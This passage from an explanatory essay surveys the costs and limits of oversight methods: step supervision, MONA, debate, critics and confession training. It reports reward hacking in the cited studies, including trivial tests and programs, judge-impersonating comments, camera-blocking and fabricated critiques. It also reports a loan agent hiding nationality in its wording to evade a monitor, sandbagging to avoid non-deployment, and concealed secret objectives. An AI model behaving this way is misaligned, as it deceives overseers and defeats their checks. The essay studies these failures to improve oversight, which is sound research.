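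The way reasoning models write makes DeepSeek's first two objections more serious. R1-Zero learned to try an approach, stop, and go back over its steps. If the model makes an error on line 3 and corrects it on line 10, a labeller who stops at the first mistake would reject the whole chain of thought, and multiplying the step scores would have a similar effect. A step checker here has to distinguish a mistake that the model later repairs from one that the answer depends on.

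There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that accuracy requires step labels. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) shows how to recover the reward for each step from each attempt's total score. Suppose one attempt uses steps A and B and scores 2, another uses A and C and scores 1, and a third uses B and C and scores 1. The only step rewards that fit these totals are 1 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. With more data and some noise, the method selects the step rewards that best fit the totals.

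The resulting error in estimating how well a new policy will do is at most proportional to

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n).

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of recorded attempts, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage, and is large if the new policy often takes steps that are rare in the data. Jia and colleagues proved that covering the individual steps is enough for learning from outcomes, as it is for process supervision. Researchers had feared that learning from outcomes would require the data to cover whole sequences of steps, which can take exponentially more data. Jia and colleagues concluded that any gap between the two kinds of supervision probably comes from the training algorithms.

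"No harder" holds only up to factors that matter in practice. If C stays the same, keeping the same bound with twice as many steps takes eight times as much data. When each step depends on all the text before it, as in a chain of thought, C can be enormous, though this makes process supervision difficult too.

The theorem assumes that each total is the sum of the true step rewards, which is a more important limit for oversight. An answer key breaks this assumption whenever it gives full marks to a solution that reached the right answer by luck. The theorem is also about how much reward a policy earns. If a person wants to approve the method as well as the result, they can't recover their approval of the method from data that doesn't record it.

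### Step signals that never overrule the outcome

Step signals have been useful in work on agents, which are models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. In *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization*, Yang, Gan and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. An AI analyser read successful attempts at a task and extracted advice from them. The method then measured whether this advice made each of the agent's actions more or less likely, and treated the change as a sign of how good the action was.

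| Training signal | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Step signal only | 28.1% |
| Outcome only | 75.0% |
| Outcome and step signal added together | 81.7% |
| Outcome, with the step signal dividing up the credit | 87.9% |

The most successful method starts from the credit A that the attempt earns for its outcome, which is positive for a relatively good attempt and negative for a relatively bad one. Action t then receives

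A × w_t, with 1 − ε ≤ w_t ≤ 1 + ε and an average weight of 1.

If a successful attempt has A = 1 and four actions, their weights might be 1.2, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.8, so every action gets some credit and the better ones get more.

The gain of 12.9 points over outcome-only training is another negative tax, at least in accuracy. The evidence is preliminary. In the paper's main results, the same two methods score 74.2% and 86.3%, a difference of 12.1 points, and the preprint leaves two training settings blank. Training also takes more compute because the analyser has to read the agent's attempts, although the agent doesn't need to make extra ones.

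However, this does little for oversight. No person judges the steps, and because ε is below 1, the step signal can never change credit from positive to negative. If an agent completes a task by doing something a supervisor would forbid, training still reinforces that action. Yang and colleagues designed the method this way because they trusted the outcome more than the step signal. A supervisor worried about cheating has less reason to trust the outcome, since it may look good because the agent cheated.

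### Rewarding a forecast instead of a result

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposed a training method in which later results do not affect the reward for an earlier step. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in situation s_i chooses an action a_i to maximise its immediate reward plus the rewards it expects later:

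r(s_i, a_i) + E[γ r(s_{i+1}, a_{i+1}) + γ² r(s_{i+2}, a_{i+2}) + …],

where γ, at most 1, discounts later rewards. Under MONA, the agent maximises only

r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i).

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this forecast without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still follow long plans, but training reinforces only plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance.

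In the main experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash received a programming problem, wrote ten test cases, and then wrote a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests on validity and correctness, but not on how well they covered the problem. The program's reward was the share of those tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers trained on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times.

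Ordinary reinforcement learning received the same rewards as MONA, including the reward for the tests, but it also gave the test-writing step credit for the program's later success. The made-up figures below show why this matters. They ignore the length penalty and use the experiment's weighting, in which the tests count for a tenth as much as the program.

| Tests the agent writes | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | What ordinary training credits to the test-writing step | What MONA credits to it |
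|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied tests | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| One easy test, ten times | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favours the easy tests, while MONA has no preference between the two.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating heavily. When asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Leaving out the sorting saved eight characters, which reduced the length penalty by 0.016. Later it wrote programs that always returned the same value. The MONA agent sorted the list and kept improving throughout training. It earned less measured reward than the ordinary agent but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

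The tax is therefore positive on one score and negative on the other. MONA performs worse on the reward that the developer can see during training, but better on the separate tests, which represent what the developer wanted. A company that had only the training reward would wrongly conclude that the safer method was worse.

Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers had to create room for improvement by telling it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They acknowledge that this probably affected how it learned. The result shows that the mechanism works, but the size of the effect may be different in ordinary training.

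A second experiment shows how little a monitor can do when later results still count. The agent summarised a loan application and then decided on it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary, but the researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time. The applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, the best score without using nationality is

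0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

The ordinary agent scored higher than this while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and to use that tone when making its decision. MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application didn't affect its decisions.

### What the overseer has to understand

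The drawback of MONA is that the agent will not learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first thought the move was a blunder, and only later understood that it was brilliant. An overseer scoring moves by how useful they looked would have discouraged it.

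The researchers did not measure this loss, and its size depends on the overseer. They proved that MONA finds the best possible policy if the forecasts are perfect. If the forecasts correctly predict how well an expert would do from each point onwards, MONA does at least as well as the expert. So MONA can do better than copying people, but it can't be relied on to find what only long trial and error would reveal.

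In a small grid-based game, forecast quality affected how far ahead an agent needed to look. The agent was meant to push one box into a hole while a camera watched, but it could earn extra reward by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes into the hole. An agent with good forecasts did the task as intended while looking only one step ahead. When the forecasts were very noisy, it needed to look further ahead to do well, but looking too far ahead led it to block the camera.

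Better forecasts take work, but replacing the overseer's forecast with a simulation undoes the protection. When the researchers tried this in the loan task, a fixed copy of the model read the summary and made the decision. The agent soon learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary again, because this led the fixed copy to the rewarded decision.

The cheapest way to produce step scores is to derive them from outcomes. Jia and colleagues proved that one such score, how much better an action does than the policy's average from the same point, can serve as an ideal step reward. This holds if the outcome measure is right. If an agent can corrupt the measure, the scores derived from it are corrupted at every step, and the developer has to pay for independent judgement.

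Approving each step is less worthwhile in fields where a result is easy to verify. Lean can check a proof no matter how it was found, so requiring a mathematician to approve each move in advance would rule out surprising proofs and add little security. MONA is most useful where the final score is unreliable but a person can still judge the individual steps. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for today's systems.

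MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. An agent could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected output without planning across steps. Keeping steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately remedies this, but the overseer then has to make more judgements.

### How fast people can check

Reinforcement learning produces far more work than people can read. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 solutions per step, or about 5.3 million in all. Contractors in OpenAI's prover-verifier experiment had 45 seconds to judge a grade-school solution. At that speed, checking all of R1-Zero's solutions would take about 67,000 hours, or 33 years of full-time work for one person. It would actually take far longer, because R1-Zero worked on harder problems and its solutions could run to tens of thousands of tokens.

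Developers can reduce the amount of human checking by training a reward model on a limited number of human judgements, as OpenAI did, but then they face the problem DeepSeek had, in which the model being trained learns to exploit the checker. Alternatively, people can check a sample of the work. Checking one per cent of R1-Zero's solutions would take about 670 hours at the same optimistic speed. Training would not have to wait for these checks if they were used only to detect problems and not to set rewards.

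Once a system is in use, people may have to check its work as it arrives. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute to them, even though AI wrote most of the production code. The company had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress.

The 88% counts changes that involved a person, whether for a few seconds or a whole day, so it doesn't measure delay. A person can also steer a change without checking its steps. The figure doesn't show that human involvement kept progress from speeding up. It does suggest that in late 2026 a leading developer was still using a lot of human attention for its own reasons, so some oversight could be added to work that people were already doing.

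The relative cost of that attention rises as models get faster. If a person spends h minutes on a share p of changes, and the model spends m minutes on each, the average extra time is

p × h / m.

Suppose a model takes 60 minutes to make each change, and people review 88% of the changes for 30 minutes each. Review then adds 44% to the model's time. If the model becomes ten times faster but the reviewers don't, review adds 440%, and the whole process becomes only 2.7 times faster. The model can work on other changes while it waits for review, but if it produces ten times as many, the company needs ten times as many reviewers or a growing share of changes will go unread.

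Checking a smaller share of the work lowers p, and for common problems a small share may be enough. In a 1% sample of R1-Zero's solutions, a trick the model used once in a thousand attempts would appear about 53 times. But the reviewers would have to recognise it. In the loan experiment, the summaries looked like ordinary financial judgement, and the bias became clear only when the researchers changed an applicant's nationality and reran the application.

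## Making honesty pay through an opponent

People who check samples of a model's work will miss faults they can't recognise. Debate rewards an opponent for exposing those faults, so a model that makes a false claim risks losing. The developer has to run the opponent and a judge, and make sure that the opponent doesn't win by trickery.

### How much the honest side has to compute

The 2018 proposal assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, which obscures the possibility that exposing a lie might take far more computation than telling it. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed games in which the honest side does little more computation than the task itself requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

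Suppose a patient person could check a solution by following written instructions for T steps, some of which call for human judgement. Debater A carries out all T steps and writes them down. Debater B either accepts the result or points to one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If people always give the same answer to the same question, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T operations. The number of questions people must answer stays constant as T grows.

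Brown-Cohen and colleagues also covered judgements on which people disagree. Their example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. A leaves out one study and predicts that 75% of people would say it has a clear flaw. If B disputes this, human raters look at only that study, and A wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

This version works only if the conclusion doesn't depend too heavily on small differences of opinion. If shifting the probability of every human answer by δ changes the probability of the final verdict by at most Kδ, then the number of human answers grows with K² and not with T. But a constant number can still be enormous. The published protocol asks for 192d² log 100 human answers about the disputed step, where d is 150K rounded up. For K = 1, that is

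192 × 150² × ln 100 ≈ 20 million.

A practical version would presumably use far fewer. The theorem shows how human effort grows with the size of the task, and the effort can be large even for a small task.

The debaters must also be able to predict human judgements, and A must write an argument that a person could in principle check in full. Irving and colleagues had hoped that a model trained by debate could answer alone once in use. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead keep the debate running during use, without the human, and trust A's answer unless B objects. The opponent therefore requires compute during use as well as training.

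The judge in a debate can need to read very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, proved that if a circuit with s logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other points to a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads that gate's location, its claimed output and its two inputs. For a million gates, that is about 23 bits. However, the first debater has to write a million values, and the analysis assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

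An opponent may not always be necessary. The classical theorems about checking a single powerful prover don't hold when the computation consults a black box such as human judgement, so the 2023 work used competing debaters. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends efficient single-prover protocols to such computations. If these protocols become practical, a developer could avoid the computation needed to run a second debater.

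### Flaws that neither side can find

Writing out the whole argument takes a lot of effort. For a large change to a program, the coding debater would have to document how and why every part works. Recursive debate avoids this by letting the debaters focus on the part they disagree about. For example, if the critic claims that one function returns the wrong value, the debaters can narrow the dispute to a single library call, and the judge only has to look up which version of the library is installed.

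Zooming in gives a dishonest debater a new trick, called an obfuscated argument. Suppose A claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A splits the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows a factor exists, but neither can find it, so B can't say which claim is false.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed B's job from finding the flaw to estimating how likely each subclaim is to be true. A then has to pick an estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. If exactly one of 100 subclaims is false and nobody knows which, B can give each a 99% chance of being true. Whichever one A picks, B's estimate will probably be off by only 0.01, so A gains almost nothing from the trick.

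Under this protocol, an honest estimator can hold its own on average against a dishonest prover with "comparable" computing. The word covers a lot. The cost of a debate, counted in calls to the prover's strategy, grows in proportion to

q × 2^(3q) × n × d³ / η²,

where q is the number of subclaims in each split, n the length of the question, d the number of levels, and η the advantage that the dishonest side may keep. The factor q × 2^(3q) is 128 for two subclaims, 163,840 for five and about 11 billion for ten. The splits therefore have to be small.

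The resources required also depend on how stable the argument is. An argument is ρ-stable if giving each subclaim a chance ε of being wrong changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4. Guaranteeing correct answers requires η to shrink in proportion to 1/ρ^(d+1), so the resources required include a factor of ρ^(2d+2). With ρ = 4 and five levels, this factor alone is almost 17 million.

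An honest prover has to find a stable way to split the problem and know the answer to every subclaim. If it can't, the protocol may reject a true conclusion. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in how an earlier preprint defined stability. Under the corrected definition, instability can still make the protocol reject correct answers, but it still doesn't help a dishonest prover win.

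### Five pairs of debaters and judges

Experiments with language models use simpler games. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a proposer tried to solve programming problems or ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from examples and applying it to a grid. A critic, another copy of the same model, said whether it agreed with the answer. The two then exchanged arguments, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right.

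The main baseline was consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer and nobody replies. Elasky and colleagues let the proposer choose its answer in both conditions rather than assigning one. They also tested shorter versions in which the judge saw only the answer, or the answer and the critic's opening statement.

They scored the judges by macro-F1 because plain accuracy can flatter a judge that accepts everything. For each kind of answer, right or wrong,

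F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses),

and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts all 100 has an accuracy of 75%, but its F1 is 0.86 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.43. A judge that catches 15 of the 25 wrong answers and rejects 5 right ones has an accuracy of 85% and a macro-F1 of 0.78.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points | Correct verdicts the judge had checked for itself: consultancy, then debate |
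|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

The last two gains are indistinguishable from zero. On the other three pairs, debate reduced the share of all answers that were wrong but accepted by the judge by 7 to 10 percentage points, while mistaken rejections stayed about the same. Accepting wrong answers is the error that matters most for training, because it rewards them.

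### What a useful critic needs

Elasky and colleagues found that the critic has to offer a "usable advantage", meaning that the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says instead of just summarising it. Models in all five pairs were generally better at checking answers than at producing them, but that wasn't enough.

One programming task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's code rejected totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the Qwen judge worked through the sample cases and approved the code. When the critic pointed out the higher minimum, the judge made up a three-node test and found the bug.

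The gpt-oss judge also received a useful objection on a different problem but dismissed it. The critic correctly said that the program failed when the input was 0, where it printed 4 instead of 1. The judge replied that the code handled this case separately, which it didn't, and approved the answer with 99% confidence.

The condition is only a plausible hypothesis, because it rests on five pairs. Both of its parts held on three pairs and neither held on the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either part would be enough alone. A developer could test both parts before paying for a critic, but would need a set of problems with known answers.

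Debate's gain also depended on the baseline, consultancy. For the large Qwen pair, the gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 with a simpler prompt for the judge, and to 3.3 with the original prompt and a judge as large as the proposer. With both changes it was 1.9, which could be chance. The gain shrank because consultancy improved, while debate scored between 0.83 and 0.85 every time. The original prompt had made the small judge too suspicious of answers that nobody else was questioning, so 7.3 points is the fairer estimate for this pair.

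### The bill for one critique

Most of the computing in a full debate bought nothing. Elasky and colleagues recorded the following for the large Qwen pair with the original prompt:

| What the judge reads | Macro-F1 | Tokens per task | Time per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.661 | 21,100 | 1.8 min | $0.016 |
| Answer and the proposer's defence (consultancy) | 0.692 | 38,000 | 3.5 min | $0.035 |
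| Answer and one critique | 0.846 | 30,600 | 1.8 min | $0.021 |
| Full debate | 0.833 | 60,300 | 5.5 min | $0.059 |

Full debate used twice as many tokens as one critique, took three times as long and cost 2.8 times as much, with no measurable gain. Judges gave the same verdict with and without the later arguments in at least 94% of cases on all three pairs where the critic helped.

Showing the judge a critique along with the answer used 45% more tokens and cost half a cent more than showing the answer alone. It raised macro-F1 by 18.5 points, or by 10.1 with the simpler prompt. It also performed better than consultancy and cost 40% less. A developer that already has models defend their answers to a judge could therefore save money by replacing the defence with a critique.

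The time advantage is less certain. The table lists 1.8 minutes both with and without a critique, although the critic needs time to write. For the puzzles, the researchers say they estimated the time from the judge's part alone, and they probably did the same here. All the figures also exclude the cost of producing the original answer, so they show the cost of judging an answer but not the percentage that judging adds to a product's running cost.

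Critiques cost more in absolute terms with more expensive models. On the puzzles, adding a critique raised the cost of a judgement from $0.06 to $0.13 with Gemini and from $0.43 to $0.76 with Claude. Macro-F1 rose by 17.7 points with Gemini and 14.0 points with Claude.

Other ways of spending the money worked less well. Adding a second consultant, which defended its own answer to the judge, made no significant difference for the large Qwen pair and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points for the small one. Replacing the 35-billion-parameter judge with the 122-billion one, and showing it only the answer, gave a score of 0.80, below that of the 35-billion judge with a critique. The larger judge is also as capable as the proposer, so using it gives up the weak judge the method was meant to preserve.

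Debate may also require more development work. In earlier work by the same team on another programming benchmark, judges accepted 90% of wrong answers after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. The researchers blamed ambiguous instructions and faulty tests, and an automated review found problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. Such mistakes do more harm in a debate because the opponent gains by finding any gap between the instructions and the tests.

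These experiments measured how well judges labelled finished answers. No model was trained on the labels, so the results don't show whether a critic would still help once the proposer had learned to evade its criticism.

### Adding a critic to a system that already debates

Adding a critique increases token use by a smaller percentage in a system that already runs several cooperating agents. In the Qwen experiment, a critique and judgement took 30,600 tokens. If one answer takes 20,000 tokens, that would add 153% to the token use of a product that writes one answer, but 17% for a product that writes nine (three in each of three rounds).

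Some of the existing computation may also be unnecessary. Ferreira and colleagues found that almost all of the benefit of cooperative debate came from the first exchange. In ten teams of mixed models, accuracy was 84.6% after one round and 87.2% after two, then stayed flat through five. Dropping the third round in the example would save 60,000 tokens, about twice what the critique and judgement use, so the retrofitted system would use 16% fewer tokens than before. But the small models in that study might not make good critics, and the developer would have to change the cooperating agents' instructions or rewards to make them opponents.

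Making the models opponents could lower the judge's accuracy. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two models look for the point their disagreement depended on, and let either adopt the other's answer. Weak judges were right 62.1% of the time on expert-level questions, against 49.2% after a standard debate. That 12.9-point gap is a large loss of accuracy if it comes from keeping the models opposed.

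However, the standard debate required each model to defend its original answer to the end, even if the other had persuaded it. The critics in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues avoided that handicap because they could agree. Jiang and colleagues also assumed that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably. Two dishonest models could agree on a falsehood, and in this protocol neither gains by exposing it.

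### Choosing which answers to criticise

A developer could save more by calling the critic only for doubtful answers. Disagreement between several attempts at a question is an obvious sign of doubt. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, tested this with two models of about eight billion parameters and 300 questions that required combining several facts. Either each model answered three times and voted, or two copies of it debated and a moderator gave the verdict. Both methods had a limit of 960 generated tokens.

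With Llama 3.1, voting was right 40.3% of the time and debate 43.7%. Choosing the better method for every question would have given 56.0%. Debating only when all three answers differed, which happened on a quarter of the questions, gave 45.0%. With the other model, Ministral 3, the same rule raised accuracy from 49.0% to 50.7%. Neither improvement was statistically significant.

The rule missed 31 of the 47 questions on which debate corrected a mistake. When all three of Llama's answers differed, debate corrected 16 mistakes and introduced 2. When at least two agreed, it corrected 31 but introduced 35. Hu and colleagues say that 66% of the helpful cases were unanimous, but by their own counts only 17 of 47 (36%) were, and the figure reaches 66% only if two-to-one votes are included. A model can be wrong consistently, and a supervisor who waits for disagreement won't call the critic when that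 happens.

This was cooperative debate on a tight budget, so it says little about how well a weak judge would do with a critic. But a developer who wants to discourage false claims doesn't have to predict where they are. It can call the critic at random. Let p be the share of answers the critic sees and c the chance that it exposes a false one. If a model gains g from an undetected falsehood and loses L from an exposed one, honesty pays when

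p × c × L > (1 − p × c) × g.

If the critic sees 10% of answers and exposes half of the false ones it sees, the penalty L has to be more than 19 times g. A penalty that large would also fall on honest models whenever the critic objected to a correct answer. In the large Qwen pair, this happened in 3.5% of all debates. Checking fewer answers saves computing but requires a larger penalty, which makes each mistaken objection more damaging.

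### When the judge is a person

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on 507 non-experts. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. Consultancy didn't improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. Accuracy started low partly because the study was designed to have about half of the participants begin with a false belief about the topic.

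Human time would account for most of the cost. Each debate had six turns of up to 100 words, which takes about two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute. At $20 an hour, that reading costs 83 cents, about 40 times as much as the Qwen critique and judgement. Weighted voting in groups raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but every extra member has to read the debate too.

A cheap AI judge would avoid this expense, but Carro and colleagues found that debate didn't reliably help weaker models judge. When the judge had no induced prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to about 79%, although that drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help. A developer therefore can't assume that a protocol that helps human judges will also help AI judges.

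### Training against a critic

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports an early experiment in which training debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. This shows that training can make debates more informative, but not that it makes the debaters better at the task.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, measured how debate training affected the model's own answers. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard mathematics problems, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the judge read the model's solution and decided whether the final answer was right. With debate, the judge also read a short critique. The trained model wrote both the solution and the critique, and the critic's reward was 1 minus the solver's.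 They used the answer key only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run that trained directly on it.

| Source of reward | Best accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weak judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Adding the critic therefore improves performance by 2.1 points over the weak judge alone, but leaves it 2.6 points below the answer-key baseline. For tasks that have no answer key, the weak judge alone is the fairer baseline. The judge itself solved only 66.7% of these problems, so the model it was supervising had become clearly better than the judge.

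The difference grew as training continued. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them, and its accuracy fell while its reward rose. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the 2.1 points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

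Debate took longer to reach its best accuracy. The researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. They also warn that the two roles may interfere with each other if they share a model, but that separate models would double the memory needed. A fixed critic would have been simpler, but preliminary runs with one did no better than the baseline.

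Rebuttals helped more in the tests by Kenton and colleagues than in those by Elasky and colleagues, at least when the judge was very weak. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. One critique then improved accuracy, and letting the solver rebut it raised accuracy further, almost to the level the normal judge reached with a single critique. The rebuttal added nothing with the normal judge. A developer might therefore use rebuttals during training and drop them when labelling finished answers.

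In early runs without a word limit, the critic also learned to write longer and longer critiques, and it won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this, but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will usually teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players. They describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which the solver's accuracy rose but the critic still learned to win with spurious objections.

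Under one version of its instructions, the critic was supposed to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because its reward rose whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one. With the very weak judge and no rebuttal, it made up quotations and accused the solver of misreading the problem. The game penalized the solver for false solutions, but it penalized the critic for false objections only when the judge saw through them.

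## Rewarding a model for reporting on itself

A critic takes extra computing and can learn to win with false objections. A developer can instead train the model to report its own faults, state how sure it is, or decline questions it probably can't answer. Each method rewards some kind of honesty, but it may also make the model worse at its main task, or only make it look worse.

### Separate rewards for the answer and the confession

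OpenAI introduced *confessions* in December 2025. After a model answers, it is prompted for a report in which it lists the objectives a good answer should have met, judges whether its answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls. A judge model scores the report for honesty alone, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare this arrangement to an anonymous tip line where a model can turn itself in, collect a reward for doing so, and keep whatever it earned by cheating.

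Keeping the rewards apart should protect performance, because training never reinforces a worse answer on the grounds that it was easier to report on. It should also protect honesty. Suppose a model has earned one point by cheating, and its report can earn another. The judge verifies a true confession 90% of the time and believes a false denial 50% of the time. The average totals are:

| | Model confesses | Model denies it |
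|---|---|---|
| Rewards kept apart | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
| Answer's point withdrawn if the cheating comes to light | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 |

A developer who uses confessions to punish cheating therefore gives the model a reason to hide it. Without that punishment, training will keep rewarding the cheating, whereas a model caught lying in a debate loses. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that confessions report misbehaviour but don't prevent it.

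### How honest the confessions became

Barak and colleagues argue that a model that can fool the judge of its answers has less reason to fool the judge of its confessions. On a hard programming task, an honest solution might pass the tests 10% of the time and a trick 50% of the time, so the trick earns more reward. Confessing to the trick is easy, because the model can point to it and the judge only has to check that one claim. An honest confession earns more reward than a denial as long as the judge verifies true confessions more often than it believes false denials.

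OpenAI tested this by using the same weak model to judge both the answer and the confession. The model being trained had to write sentences with a set number of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write the required number after each sentence, such as "(12)", whatever the true count was. As training went on, the judge caught fewer of the answers that broke the rule, while the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100%.

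That is one task with an unusually clear fault. In a later training run, Barak and colleagues looked at several kinds of misbehaviour that the confession training hadn't covered. The training made the model more likely to admit misbehaviour and to count it as a failed objective. It changed little when the model had behaved well, because even before it the model seldom accused itself wrongly.

Results apparently got worse on one test, in which the model was told that OpenAI would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, giving it a reason to fail on purpose. The trained model often admitted to submitting wrong answers but left out why. Models were also less likely to confess when they had broken a rule out of confusion. And because a confession has a fixed structure, it may miss problems that nobody thought to ask about. On OpenAI's own monitorability tests, a monitor that read the confession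 often did worse than one that read the chain of thought, although the confession helped in some cases.

### What confession training does to the main task

Rewarding confessions separately from answers doesn't guarantee that confession training leaves the answers unaffected. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that this training changes the same weights the model uses for ordinary work, so it could in theory make that work worse. Barak and colleagues compare the model's confessions before and after training, but not its answers.

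Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, did look for side effects, using a simpler method. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges. In half, the model gave a false answer to a school-level question and admitted it when asked. In the other half, it answered correctly and said so. The researchers then gave it long tasks with an objective, such as booking only American Airlines flights even when they cost far more, and told it to keep that objective secret.

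When asked directly, the original GPT-4.1 never admitted to having a secret objective. The fine-tuned model nearly always did, and it almost never claimed one when it had none, which gave an F1 score of 0.98. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. But the model carried out the secret objectives as often as before.

The fine-tuned model's scores on three hard benchmarks in science, mathematics and expert knowledge didn't differ significantly from GPT-4.1's. It had learned from the training data to give short answers, and the researchers had to prompt it to reason step by step to fully match GPT-4.1. Fine-tuning more clearly reduced how often the model followed the developer's instruction when a user's conflicted with it, from 72% of the time for GPT-4.1 to 61%.

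Li and colleagues traced this loss to the step in which the model learns to give false answers. A developer can't just leave that step out, because the model revealed no details of its secret objectives when the researchers trained it only to admit errors they had written into the conversation for it. The loss of obedience may also have inflated the result, since the model had to disobey an instruction to keep quiet in order to confess. Li and colleagues doubt that this was the main reason it confessed.

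A developer can avoid these side effects by separating the model that confesses from the one that does the task. In *Split Personality Training*, the honest persona is a small set of added weights that the system switches off while the main model works, so training it can't change the main model's answers. Li and colleagues tried a similar setup in which the ordinary GPT-4.1 did the tasks and the fine-tuned version answered questions about them afterwards. This setup detected secret objectives slightly less well, recovered noticeably fewer details, and was easier to mislead with an innocent cover story.

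Confessions require little computing when the model is in use, because it writes a report only on request, as with follow-up questions. In training, they require computing continually. The judge needs no answer key, so OpenAI could add confessions to all its reinforcement learning, and Barak and colleagues want the computing used for them to grow in proportion to the total. If a confession is a twentieth as long as the work it describes, it adds 5% to the text generated, and the judge needs more computing to read and score it.

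### Scoring stated confidence

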